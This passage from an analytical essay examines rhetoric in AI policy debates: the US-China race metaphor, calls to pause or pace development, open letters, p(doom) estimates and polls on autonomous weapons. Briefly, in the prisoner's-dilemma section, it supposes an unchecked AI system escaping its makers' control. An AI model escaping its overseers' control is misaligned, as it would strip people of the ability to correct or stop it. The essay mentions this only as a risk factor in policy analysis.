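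Chinese officials have mostly not described AI as a race, at least in public. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to a 2017 plan in which China's State Council aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal is competitive, but the government's main AI strategy, called AI+, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state planning commission has compared AI to technologies that no country "won": the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

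If China mainly wants AI in its factories while American companies want AGI, they are not racing toward the same goal. Investment figures partly support this view. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, and a government with a secret AGI programme would not describe it in a published plan. Perhaps the best evidence against such a programme is that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which a state project of that size would probably need.

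### Where the finish line is

The race to the Moon ended when astronauts planted a flag. Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such endpoint, because each side will keep developing new capabilities. In their view, a country could win a military AI race permanently only by destroying or subjugating its rival. They think officials who have this in mind should say so and let the public debate it.

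The most plausible finish line is a system that can improve itself. If each improvement made the next one come faster, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and a self-improving system would still need chips and electricity. Amodei wrote in his September essay that self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. That makes the question less hypothetical, but if several companies get there at about the same time, perhaps none would gain a decisive lead.

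American officials have also disagreed about where the finish line is. According to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration feared that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently, and the government restricted China's access to advanced chips. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. His colleague David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips. Both administrations said they were racing China, but officials used the metaphor to support both withholding chips and selling them.

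Arbel and Tokson point out that the leader in AI often helps its rivals catch up, whereas a runner who speeds up normally leaves the others further behind. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

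Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries and companies have kept their leads in some technologies for decades, including stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. An AI developer whose advantage comes from a clever algorithm will probably lose it quickly, while one whose advantage comes from owning more chips may keep it longer.

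### What the race is an argument for

Companies have invoked a race with China to seek public funding, lighter regulation and looser copyright rules. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, including in support of looser copyright rules.

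A company's financial interest doesn't make its claim false, and some of these speakers probably believe what they say. But they still need to show how much a particular rule would affect the country's position. A two-week safety test would have a very different effect from a two-year one, and "China will win" does not distinguish between them. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they want governments to weigh it against other things, as governments do when they regulate drugs or cars.

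### Whether talking about a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of an AI race and of describing AI development as one. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely.

Saying that the United States and China are in a race could start one. If American officials announce a race and increase spending, Chinese officials might conclude that the United States is seeking dominance and increase their own. The Americans could then cite the Chinese spending as proof that they were right. Scholars of international relations call this kind of spiral a *security dilemma*, because each side's attempt to protect itself makes both less safe.

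McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, cites Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who argue that the United States built up its nuclear weapons largely because it wrongly believed that first Germany and then the Soviet Union had overtaken it. The evidence about AI is much thinner. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about.

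Defenders of the metaphor reply that the competition exists whatever anyone calls it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded much of this in 2018, when they wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also takes the rivalry between the United States and China seriously, while asking whether the race itself may be the greatest risk. In a Lowy Institute essay, the answer depends on whether AI will be a more important weapon than the nuclear bomb, and on whether the two countries are in a struggle for survival, as in the Second World War, or a contest for advantage, as in the Cold War.

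This reply refutes the claim that talk alone created the competition, but Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not make that claim. It does not show how much the talk adds to the competition. Researchers could test part of the effect by describing the same facts to officials as either a "race" or a "competition" and asking them how much safety testing they would give up to stay ahead.

### Pause, brake and pace

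People who want slower development have mostly kept the image of movement but want the runners to slow down or stop. The word "pause", used in the 2023 letter, suggests a temporary stop before a return to normal speed. "Brake" suggests a vehicle approaching danger with a driver who can still control it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may become necessary but that any laboratory would lose too much if it were to "pull the brake alone". The phrase combines a car race, where each driver loses ground by braking, with a train, where one passenger can stop everybody by pulling the emergency brake. Those who want an international agreement are asking governments to create a way to stop all the laboratories together, like the train's brake, because each laboratory can already stop on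 its own.

The prisoner's dilemma in the headline is a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose, with invented scores, that two laboratories get 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both race, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. A promise to slow down will not hold without some penalty for breaking it, because each laboratory would gain by racing.

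This result depends on how good it is to race alone. If an unchecked system might escape its makers' control, racing alone might be worth only 2. A laboratory would then prefer to slow down if it was confident that its rival would too, and a reliable way to check on the rival could be enough. The race metaphor makes this possibility hard to see, because a runner has no reason to regret finishing first.

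"Pace" is the mildest of the three words. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). They wanted the ability to control the speed, but pacing doesn't always mean slowing down, and marathon pacemakers often help others run faster.

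That flexibility probably made the statement easier to endorse. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it even though they compete directly, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Journalists replaced the word with a stronger one. The headline of Nolan's (2026) report, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, used the phrase "slowdown plan", while her first sentence added that the tools were for use if slowing down ever became necessary.

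Amodei has used several of these images. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, while AI advances "at a lightning pace". The comparison presents slow government as the problem, which suggests speeding it up as the remedy. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that he also presented AI as a strategic weapon of states. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking the industry to coordinate its speed. These views are consistent if a country needs a lead before it can safely slow down. But an audience that has heard for years that second place means subjugation may not want to give up any of that lead for safety.

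Trump replied in the same vocabulary, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He therefore accepted that someone controls the pace and could slow it, which many advocates of a race deny when they call it unstoppable. The day before, his government had announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents. Talk of a race evidently doesn't prevent all cooperation, although handling incidents together requires much less of each side than limiting how fast it develops AI.

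### China as a rival without scruples

When Americans talk of a race, the rival is nearly always China, often portrayed as ruthless. In an essay against AI regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* describes the country as an "all-purpose bogeyman" for opponents of slowing down. Allies of the technology industry attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a discussion of AI's dangers with two Chinese scholars. Some people also blamed Chinese propaganda for Americans' opposition to new data centres. Experts told Semafor that this explanation was far-fetched, because Chinese state media tend to take up American disputes that have already begun.

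McInerney studied this language in American coverage, using daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023. She argues that speakers often turn a dispute between governments into a clash between civilisations. An American general said in 2023 that his country was a Judeo-Christian society with "a moral compass", and that not everybody had one. A commentator traced China's supposed advantage to Confucius and wrote of its citizens' "docility". If the countries differ in their people's character rather than their governments' policies, negotiation looks pointless, because character is harder to change.

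McInerney's term "yellow techno-peril" comes from the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear that Asian peoples would overrun Europe and America. In the 1980s, many Americans directed similar fears at Japan, a democracy and an ally, because its carmakers were doing well. In 1982 two men from the Detroit car industry beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death, blaming him for lost jobs. McInerney sees the same suspicion spreading from a foreign government to anyone who looks Asian in the China Initiative, a US programme against economic espionage that began in 2018. An investigation by *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

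That percentage doesn't prove bias by itself, since a programme aimed at Chinese espionage would probably charge many people with ties to China. The investigation's finding that "China Initiative" became a label for cases with any connection to the country is more troubling. McInerney searched for phrases such as "AI arms race" and picked out relevant articles, so she can show how the stereotype works, but not how common it is in news about China or whether it makes readers more hostile.

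She accepts that criticism of the Chinese government is legitimate, including criticism of its violence against Uyghur Muslims. It is useful to distinguish claims about an organisation's conduct from claims about the nature of a people. Anthropic specified who did what in its accusation about fraudulent accounts, and investigators can check it. The claim that China will ignore any limit on AI is a prediction that needs its own evidence, and the record on autonomous weapons does not make China the obvious villain. In the UN vote of October 2026, China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. The abstention commits China to nothing, but it is weak evidence that China rejects every rule.

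### Terrorists, dictators and warlords

Campaigners against autonomous weapons also invoke stock enemies. In its 2015 letter, the Future of Life Institute warned that the weapons would reach terrorists, dictators who want to control their populations and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. Readers in any country can condemn these figures without accusing their own army. But these figures draw attention away from the states that develop and buy most of the weapons.

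Terrorists' interest in drones is well documented. War on the Rocks recounts that Islamic State carried out a drone attack in 2016 and announced a unit called the "Unmanned Aircraft of the Mujahedeen" the following year. This shows that an armed group can adopt a cheap new technology quickly, but not that it can build or obtain large numbers of weapons that choose their own targets, as the stock terrorist does in *Slaughterbots*.

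War on the Rocks argues that terrorists would find poor autonomous weapons more acceptable than states would. An army that hits the wrong people with an expensive, inaccurate system wastes money and faces political trouble. These worries restrain terrorist groups less, and such groups have often tolerated imprecise weapons. That is a reason to watch armed groups closely, but the argument depends on how they choose weapons, and some of them also need local support that indiscriminate killing would destroy.

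A dictator who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and autonomous weapons would remove that worry. The same argument would apply to an elected government that used these weapons against protesters, so the word "dictator" makes the argument more alarming but adds little to its reasoning.

Supporters of autonomous weapons also invoke terrorists, as the weapons' targets. Many survey experiments have made terrorists the target too. Rosendorf and colleagues, for example, asked Americans about an attack on Boko Haram. If people approve of almost anything that kills terrorists, those experiments may have overstated support for the weapons.

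In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong targets, and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk. The identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Respondents in China were more supportive of the weapons overall than those in the other countries.

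The result suggests that the earlier findings on risk were not specific to Americans, and that using terrorists as targets had not greatly distorted them. It is weaker evidence that who the enemy is doesn't matter, because terrorists and aggressive states are both villains, and the researchers did not test an opponent whom respondents might see as harmless or in the right. The experiment may also have missed a small difference.

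*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from advice on non-lethal tasks to fully autonomous lethal force. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Support for military AI in general was higher among people with hawkish views on foreign policy and among Europeans who distrusted Russia. It was also higher among people who saw greater risks in AI, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some respondents may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary.

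These are only correlations. Still, a named neighbour with a recent record of invasion may affect opinion where an invented "aggressive state" does not. That would fit Horowitz's finding, reported in Duck of Minerva, that support for autonomous weapons rose when they would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. A campaigner who mentions Russia to show how the weapons might be misused could therefore persuade some listeners that their own side needs them.

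### Innocent victims and dehumanised targets

The villain's counterpart is the innocent victim, typically a woman or a child. The phrase "women and children" signals that the dead posed no threat, but it also implies that dead men probably did. The law protects all civilians, and a weapon that classified every adult man near a battle as a fighter could spare women and children while unlawfully killing many civilian men. Advocates who object to the best-known reported use of an autonomous weapon against people, in Libya, also need an argument that covers soldiers, because the targets there were retreating fighters.

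*Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes two studies in which Lushenko and his co-authors varied what Americans read about the targets of US drone strikes. One study varied the targets' skin colour and location, and the other varied their sex, gender role and race. These differences had little effect on support for the strikes, but support was highest among people who read none of these details. Lushenko infers that knowing more about a target may lower support, whoever the target is. If so, campaigners might achieve as much by describing any victim as a particular person as by choosing the most innocent one. But the studies were about people whom the United States had decided to attack, and opinion may respond differently to a child killed by mistake.

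Lushenko distinguishes two kinds of dehumanisation. *Animalistic* dehumanisation compares people to animals, for example by calling an enemy vermin, and works through contempt and disgust. *Mechanistic* dehumanisation treats people as objects or data and produces indifference. The campaign's complaint that machines reduce people to data points concerns mechanistic dehumanisation. The complaint is partly a moral claim about what happens to the victim and partly a prediction that the public will accept killing more easily.

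Researchers have argued that remote warfare lowers the psychological barriers to killing, but Lushenko finds little evidence that this increases public support for new weapons, a link they had hardly tested. Support for a strike could also come first and lead people to think less of those it kills. Lushenko and his colleagues have fielded an experiment in the United States, with a parallel version for Israelis, that varies whether words or pictures present the targets and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. In November 2025, he predicted that images that turn people into objects would have more effect than insulting words.

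### The soldier who never gets angry

Supporters of autonomous weapons have an appealing stereotype of their own, a robot soldier that feels no rage, fear or desire for revenge. Its best-known advocate, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, argued that such a machine could obey the laws of war better than people do. As evidence of how people behave, he cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians.

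Evidence that soldiers behave badly shows room for improvement, but it doesn't show that machines would do better. A machine feels no anger, but it can still kill a farmer because its software mistook his spade for a rifle. It also can't refuse an unlawful order out of pity. Replacing soldiers with machines would prevent the massacres that happen because soldiers lose control, but not those that happen because soldiers calmly follow orders.

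Critics of autonomous weapons often compare them with an idealised human. Heller (2023), a professor of international law, groups their claims under headings such as "Only Humans Have Morality" and "Only Humans Suffer". Even if those claims are true of humans as a species, they may reveal little about how a frightened 19-year-old behaves at a checkpoint. A fair comparison would test trained soldiers and a specific weapon in the same situations, and count the unlawful killings by each and the orders that soldiers refuse.

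Supporters add that machines keep their own side's soldiers out of danger. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) rejects the premise that remote warfare simply saves lives and the idea that keeping a human in charge from a distance is enough. It argues that soldiers on the ground can signal a commitment to the rules of war and make an occupation more humane, and that the risk to their lives discourages aggressors from fighting endlessly. This last argument applies to remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones. It also requires a government to expose its own troops to danger so that it will hesitate before starting a war, a policy that would be hard to defend to the troops' families.

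## Expert authority, signatures and numbers

Arkin's case for robot soldiers is more persuasive because he is a roboticist, and to some extent it should be. Few people can check whether a machine could learn to tell a civilian from a combatant, so they rely on someone who has worked on the problem. But his expertise in robotics is much less useful for judging whether an army losing a war would leave the safeguards switched on.

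An appeal to authority is good evidence when the experts know the subject, reached their views independently, and agree on the claim the speaker actually makes.

Endorsements from several experts are stronger evidence when the experts judge independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each expert judges such claims correctly 70% of the time. If one expert endorses the claim, its probability rises to 70%. If three endorse it independently, the odds in its favour are (0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, a probability of about 93%. If the second and third only repeat what the first told them, the probability stays at 70%, and another 3,000 names added in the same way would not raise it.

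### Five open letters

Advocates in the two debates often cite five open letters. The Future of Life Institute organised the letters of 2015, March 2023 and October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety organised the May 2023 letter.

| Date | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | AI and robotics researchers, joined by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
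| March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including Stuart Russell, Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI |
| October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and eventually more than 100,000 others | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
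| July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |

Human Rights Watch reported that more than 3,500 scientists and 20,000 other people had signed the 2015 letter by June 2018. The AI researchers among them were well placed to judge its claim that the weapons would be feasible within years, but had less expertise on its other main claim, that governments would start an arms race. Hawking's expertise was in physics and Chomsky's was in linguistics, so their signatures did more to publicize the letter than to support its claims.

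Bannon and Prince Harry know no more than most people about controlling a superintelligence. But their signatures show that people with very different politics can support the same demand, which matters because their letter makes public support a condition. The employees who signed in July 2026 have the most direct knowledge of the systems, including some their companies have not released. But they asked for an international effort, and they cannot learn from working on a model whether China would accept inspections.

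None of the letters fully meets the condition of independence. Researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, and later signatories can see who has already signed. Russell signed all four letters from 2015 to 2025, so adding up the totals counts him four times. Working for competing companies makes the employees more independent of one another, but many of them have colleagues, and sometimes shares, in common. Separately, the pause letter's early list included false signatures, among them one in Altman's name.

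Broad wording matters most when readers judge whether signatories agree on the claim. A laboratory head who plans to keep building AI and a campaigner who wants his laboratory closed could both sign the sentence of May 2023, and people close to both positions did. The 2015 letter opposed "offensive" weapons, so a researcher who approved of automatic missile defences could sign it beside one who did not. The word "pace" made the employees' statement similarly broad.

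The pause letter was more specific and provoked more dispute among researchers. Its signatories still did not all share the same fear. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted early signatories and found that relatively few were worried about AI threatening humanity. Many cared more about how fast companies were competing. A headline such as "30,000 fear AI apocalypse" would have misrepresented them.

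The number of signatures on an open letter measures, at best, how many people accept the weakest reasonable reading of its text. We also can't calculate what share of the people who read the letter signed it, because it doesn't list those who declined.

### Warnings from inside the companies

English and American courts sometimes admit a second-hand statement because it damaged the interests of the person who made it, and people seldom invent such things about themselves. Altman seemed to be giving testimony of this kind when he told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the technology could go "quite wrong", and when he signed the extinction statement two weeks later. A car maker, for example, would expect to sell fewer cars after warning that they could kill people.

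When an AI executive warns that the company's product might end the world, many listeners hear marketing, because the warning implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors. Some add that the companies want rules that would burden smaller rivals. Listeners who trust the warning and those who doubt it disagree mainly about how likely the executive would be to issue it without believing the danger was serious.

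Suppose a listener puts the chance of a serious danger at 10%, and thinks executives would warn of it 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener's estimate should rise to 25%. A more cynical listener, who thinks executives would give the warning 50% of the time even if the danger were not real, because it attracts money, should move only to about 12%. Both reason correctly from their beliefs about companies. Repeating the warning will not bring their estimates together, but evidence of what the speaker gave up by making it might.

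Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Departing staff are an unrepresentative group because the most worried employees have the most reason to leave, though those who stay are no more representative, since the company pays them.

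People who build the technology have also warned against autonomous weapons. In 2017 the founders and chief executives of 116 AI and robotics companies wrote that they felt "especially responsible in raising this alarm", since others might turn their technology into weapons. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian manufacturer, had gone further in 2014 by refusing to build armed robots that act without a human. It said it would put ethics ahead of possible revenue, though the amount it gave up cannot be known.

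A promise about the speaker's own conduct is easier to check than a warning. According to Human Rights Watch, more than 2,850 individuals and 223 companies and other organisations pledged in July 2018 not to take part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2018, under pressure from more than 3,000 employees, Google promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Advocates who still cite Google's principles as proof of what the industry thinks should mention the reversal.

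### The Secretary-General, the Red Cross and the Pope

In November 2018 Guterres called autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", a phrase that Human Rights Watch (2019) repeated in support of a ban. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Neither man is an expert on targeting software, but their claims are moral ones and don't require that expertise.

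It is harder to say what would make someone an expert on right and wrong. Engineers can test a colleague's prediction about a sensor, but no comparable test shows whose moral judgement is reliable. People defer to moral authorities partly because of how they have lived and partly because they seem to have no stake in the result, as with Guterres, who has no army to equip. Catholics have a further reason to listen to the Pope, but the Vatican also makes arguments that an atheist can assess, for instance that an autonomous weapon "could never be a morally responsible subject". A defender of the weapons can agree and reply that the commander is responsible.

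The ICRC has both moral authority and legal expertise. It has worked with the law of war since the nineteenth century, so its view that the law requires people to make certain judgements before an attack deserves weight as a legal opinion. It has also spoken of "a sense of deep discomfort" among the public about weapons beyond human control, but that is a claim about public opinion, which its legal experience doesn't establish.

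Moral endorsements overlap as much as scientific ones. In 2014 more than 20 winners of the Nobel Peace Prize backed a pre-emptive ban, and more than 160 religious leaders signed a separate declaration. Archbishop Desmond Tutu signed both. The Nobel Women's Initiative, which helped organise the laureates' letter, sat on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so the campaign was partly endorsing itself. The range of signatories to the religious declaration is more impressive than their number, because Buddhists, Catholics, Jews, Muslims, Protestants and Quakers start from different teachings.

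### What a probability of doom refers to

*P(doom)* is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Journalists often list these figures side by side, although the people who gave them were estimating different things. Hinton's 10 to 20% was for AI systems taking control from humans. Amodei's 25%, which he gave in September 2025, was for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. The Harvard audience's initial median of 50% was based on the assumption that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded.

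Such an assumption can change the answer a great deal. Imagine a researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% if nobody restrains the companies and 5% if somebody does, and who gives the first possibility a 40% chance. Her overall estimate is

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23.

A campaigner could quote her as saying 50%, a journalist 23% and a company 5%, and none of them would have invented a number.

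Surveys avoid some of this confusion by giving many people the same question. Katja Grace, whose study of Szilárd came up earlier, leads the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 she and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Different respondents answered different versions of the question about catastrophe:

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
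|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The third outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, yet its median is twice as high. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake when they gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break than to a diplomatic break alone. Mentioning loss of control may give respondents a story to imagine. The means differ by much less than the medians. Round numbers probably exaggerate the gap between the medians, because many people choose either 5% or 10%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

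The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. An advocate can therefore cite either 5% or 19% without misquoting the survey. Answers about timing depended even more on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but a 50% chance that every *occupation* would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer.

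In their 2023 presentation "The AI Dilemma", the campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey as showing that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. They did not mention that the survey had asked about extinction *or* severe disempowerment, that only 738 of the roughly 4,300 researchers contacted had replied, or that fewer than 200 of those had answered this version of the question, which had the highest median. These omissions made the claim shorter and made it seem to represent more experts.

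Harris and Raskin compared the result to boarding a plane after half of its engineers had said it had a 10% chance of crashing. Aircraft engineers can base such an estimate on test flights and crash records, but AI researchers have no past cases of civilisations building advanced AI. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge that experts often forecast poorly. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38%. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, so it isn't clear which group's estimate is more reliable.

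Sceptics can also quote the 2023 survey selectively, by citing only the finding that about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Someone can believe that and still give extinction a 5% chance, a far higher risk than any aviation regulator would accept.

### Sixty-one per cent in 26 countries

Opponents of autonomous weapons use numbers mainly to claim that they speak for the public. Their legal reason is the Martens Clause, which refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch (2018) explained that diplomats adopted the clause at the end of the nineteenth century because they could not foresee every new weapon.

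In *Heed the Call*, a longer report from the same year, Human Rights Watch cited polls, open letters, company pledges, a declaration by religious leaders and government speeches as evidence of that conscience. It also cited the 75 organisations in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which it coordinated. A campaign's existence is some evidence that people care, but it isn't independent evidence for the campaign's own claim. The United States rejected the legal step, telling other governments that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, though it accepted that conscience was relevant to the ethical discussion.

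The campaign's best-known figure comes from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of ...* (2019). Ipsos polled 18,795 adults online in November and December 2018. It told them that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, and that these weapons differed from current drones. It then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. The description is clear, but mentioning a UN review of moral implications hints that something may be wrong with the weapons.

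Opposition to autonomous weapons ranged from 78% in Turkey to 37% in India. It fell below half in India, Israel, Brazil and Japan, but only 14% of Japanese respondents supported the weapons, which means many were undecided. Ipsos cautioned that in ten of the countries, including China, India, Russia and Turkey, its online panel was more affluent and connected than the general population.

The 61% is also an average of country results, not a share of humanity. India and Hungary had about 500 respondents each, and their results average about 56% opposed. Weighted by population, the figure would be about 37%, because India has more than a hundred times as many people as Hungary. Ipsos warned in *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) that such an average is "not intended to suggest a total result".

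A similar poll in 23 countries had found 56% opposed in January 2017, so Human Rights Watch saw public sentiment "hardening". The three countries added in 2018 don't explain the rise, because the average is still 61% without them. But opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey. If Ipsos averaged the earlier results in the same way, those two countries account for about two-fifths of the total increase. Changes in the panels or the slightly revised question may partly explain such large swings in under two years.

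Advocates then changed what the figure was about:

- Ipsos had asked about *use*, but the press release Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *61% opposed to the development of Killer Robots* (2019) announced opposition to *development*. A person might oppose using a weapon and still want engineers to develop it, perhaps to learn how to defend against it.
- The headline of Common Dreams' *Call for Global Ban as Poll Shows Overwhelming Public Opposition* (2019) made 61% "overwhelming".
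- After a repeat poll, Human Rights Watch (2021) gave opposition as 62%, and as 75% among people with a firm opinion. Leaving out the 17% who were unsure produced the higher figure. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) put the average at 61%, almost unchanged from 2018.

Headlines can also emphasize support for autonomous weapons over opposition. In 2017 Ipsos titled a release *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, although the same poll found that a majority across the countries surveyed opposed their use.

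An earlier survey by the Open Roboethics initiative had just over 1,000 participants from 54 countries, an average of about 19 per country. Robohub presented the result as the view of a "global majority" while acknowledging that the sample was not representative. *Heed the Call* repeated the finding that 56% opposed the weapons but left that warning out of its main text. Its better evidence was a Belgian poll of about 1,000 people, which asked about the policy itself. Sixty per cent thought Belgium should support efforts towards a ban, and 23% disagreed.

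### What Horowitz and Carpenter disagreed about

In a 2016 experiment, Horowitz challenged the use of such polls as evidence of the public conscience. Without context, 48% of his American respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Support rose when he presented them as necessary, so he concluded that it was "too early" to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

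Carpenter objected to that conclusion more than to the experiment. She argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, whereas Horowitz had asked what they would accept when it was useful. More people will approve of torture if a pollster tells them that a bomb is ticking and that torture works, but this doesn't show that they see nothing wrong with torture. A commenter under Horowitz's reply, evidently Carpenter, wrote that he had asked people "to turn their consciences off long enough to answer". In her survey, where people explained their answers in their own words, most supporters of the weapons wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

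Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, only to test how firm opposition was. Many respondents know little about the subject and may have no settled view. Open-ended questions have faults too, since people struggle to put moral feelings into words, and someone who hates all weapons will oppose autonomous ones for reasons unrelated to autonomy. In the longer version of his reply at Duck of Minerva, he added that the clause does not limit conscience to judgements that ignore consequences.

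Carpenter is right that changing their minds under pressure doesn't prove that people lack a conscience. Most people, for example, think killing is wrong but make an exception for self-defence. But her reply is stronger against Horowitz's scenarios, which concerned military advantage, than against the later experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, in which support rose because fewer civilians would die. Sparing civilians is as moral a reason as any that opponents gave. *Algorithmic Aversion?* calls a concern *contingent* if better technology could remove it. If much of the opposition is contingent, a poll taken today is poor support for a permanent ban, though it may be good support for restricting existing weapons.

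Both relied on American respondents, and Carpenter wanted data from more countries. Rosendorf and colleagues have since supplied some with a four-country experiment, which Peace Research Center Prague summarised. A newer result from Jungherr and colleagues is less favourable to the campaign. They asked people in nine countries how appropriate it was for an AI-controlled *defence* system to detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. It did not fall below 4 in Germany, where 72% had opposed autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll.

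Some of that difference may reflect Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and some must come from the question's wording, since "defence system" and "enemy units" sound much more acceptable than machines choosing whom to attack. The researchers also asked whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who objected on principle rated the system lower, as the campaign would expect. But ratings were much more strongly associated with a general belief in AI's benefits (0.74 on a standardised scale, against −0.17 for principled opposition), so a poll about autonomous weapons may partly measure how people feel about AI in general.

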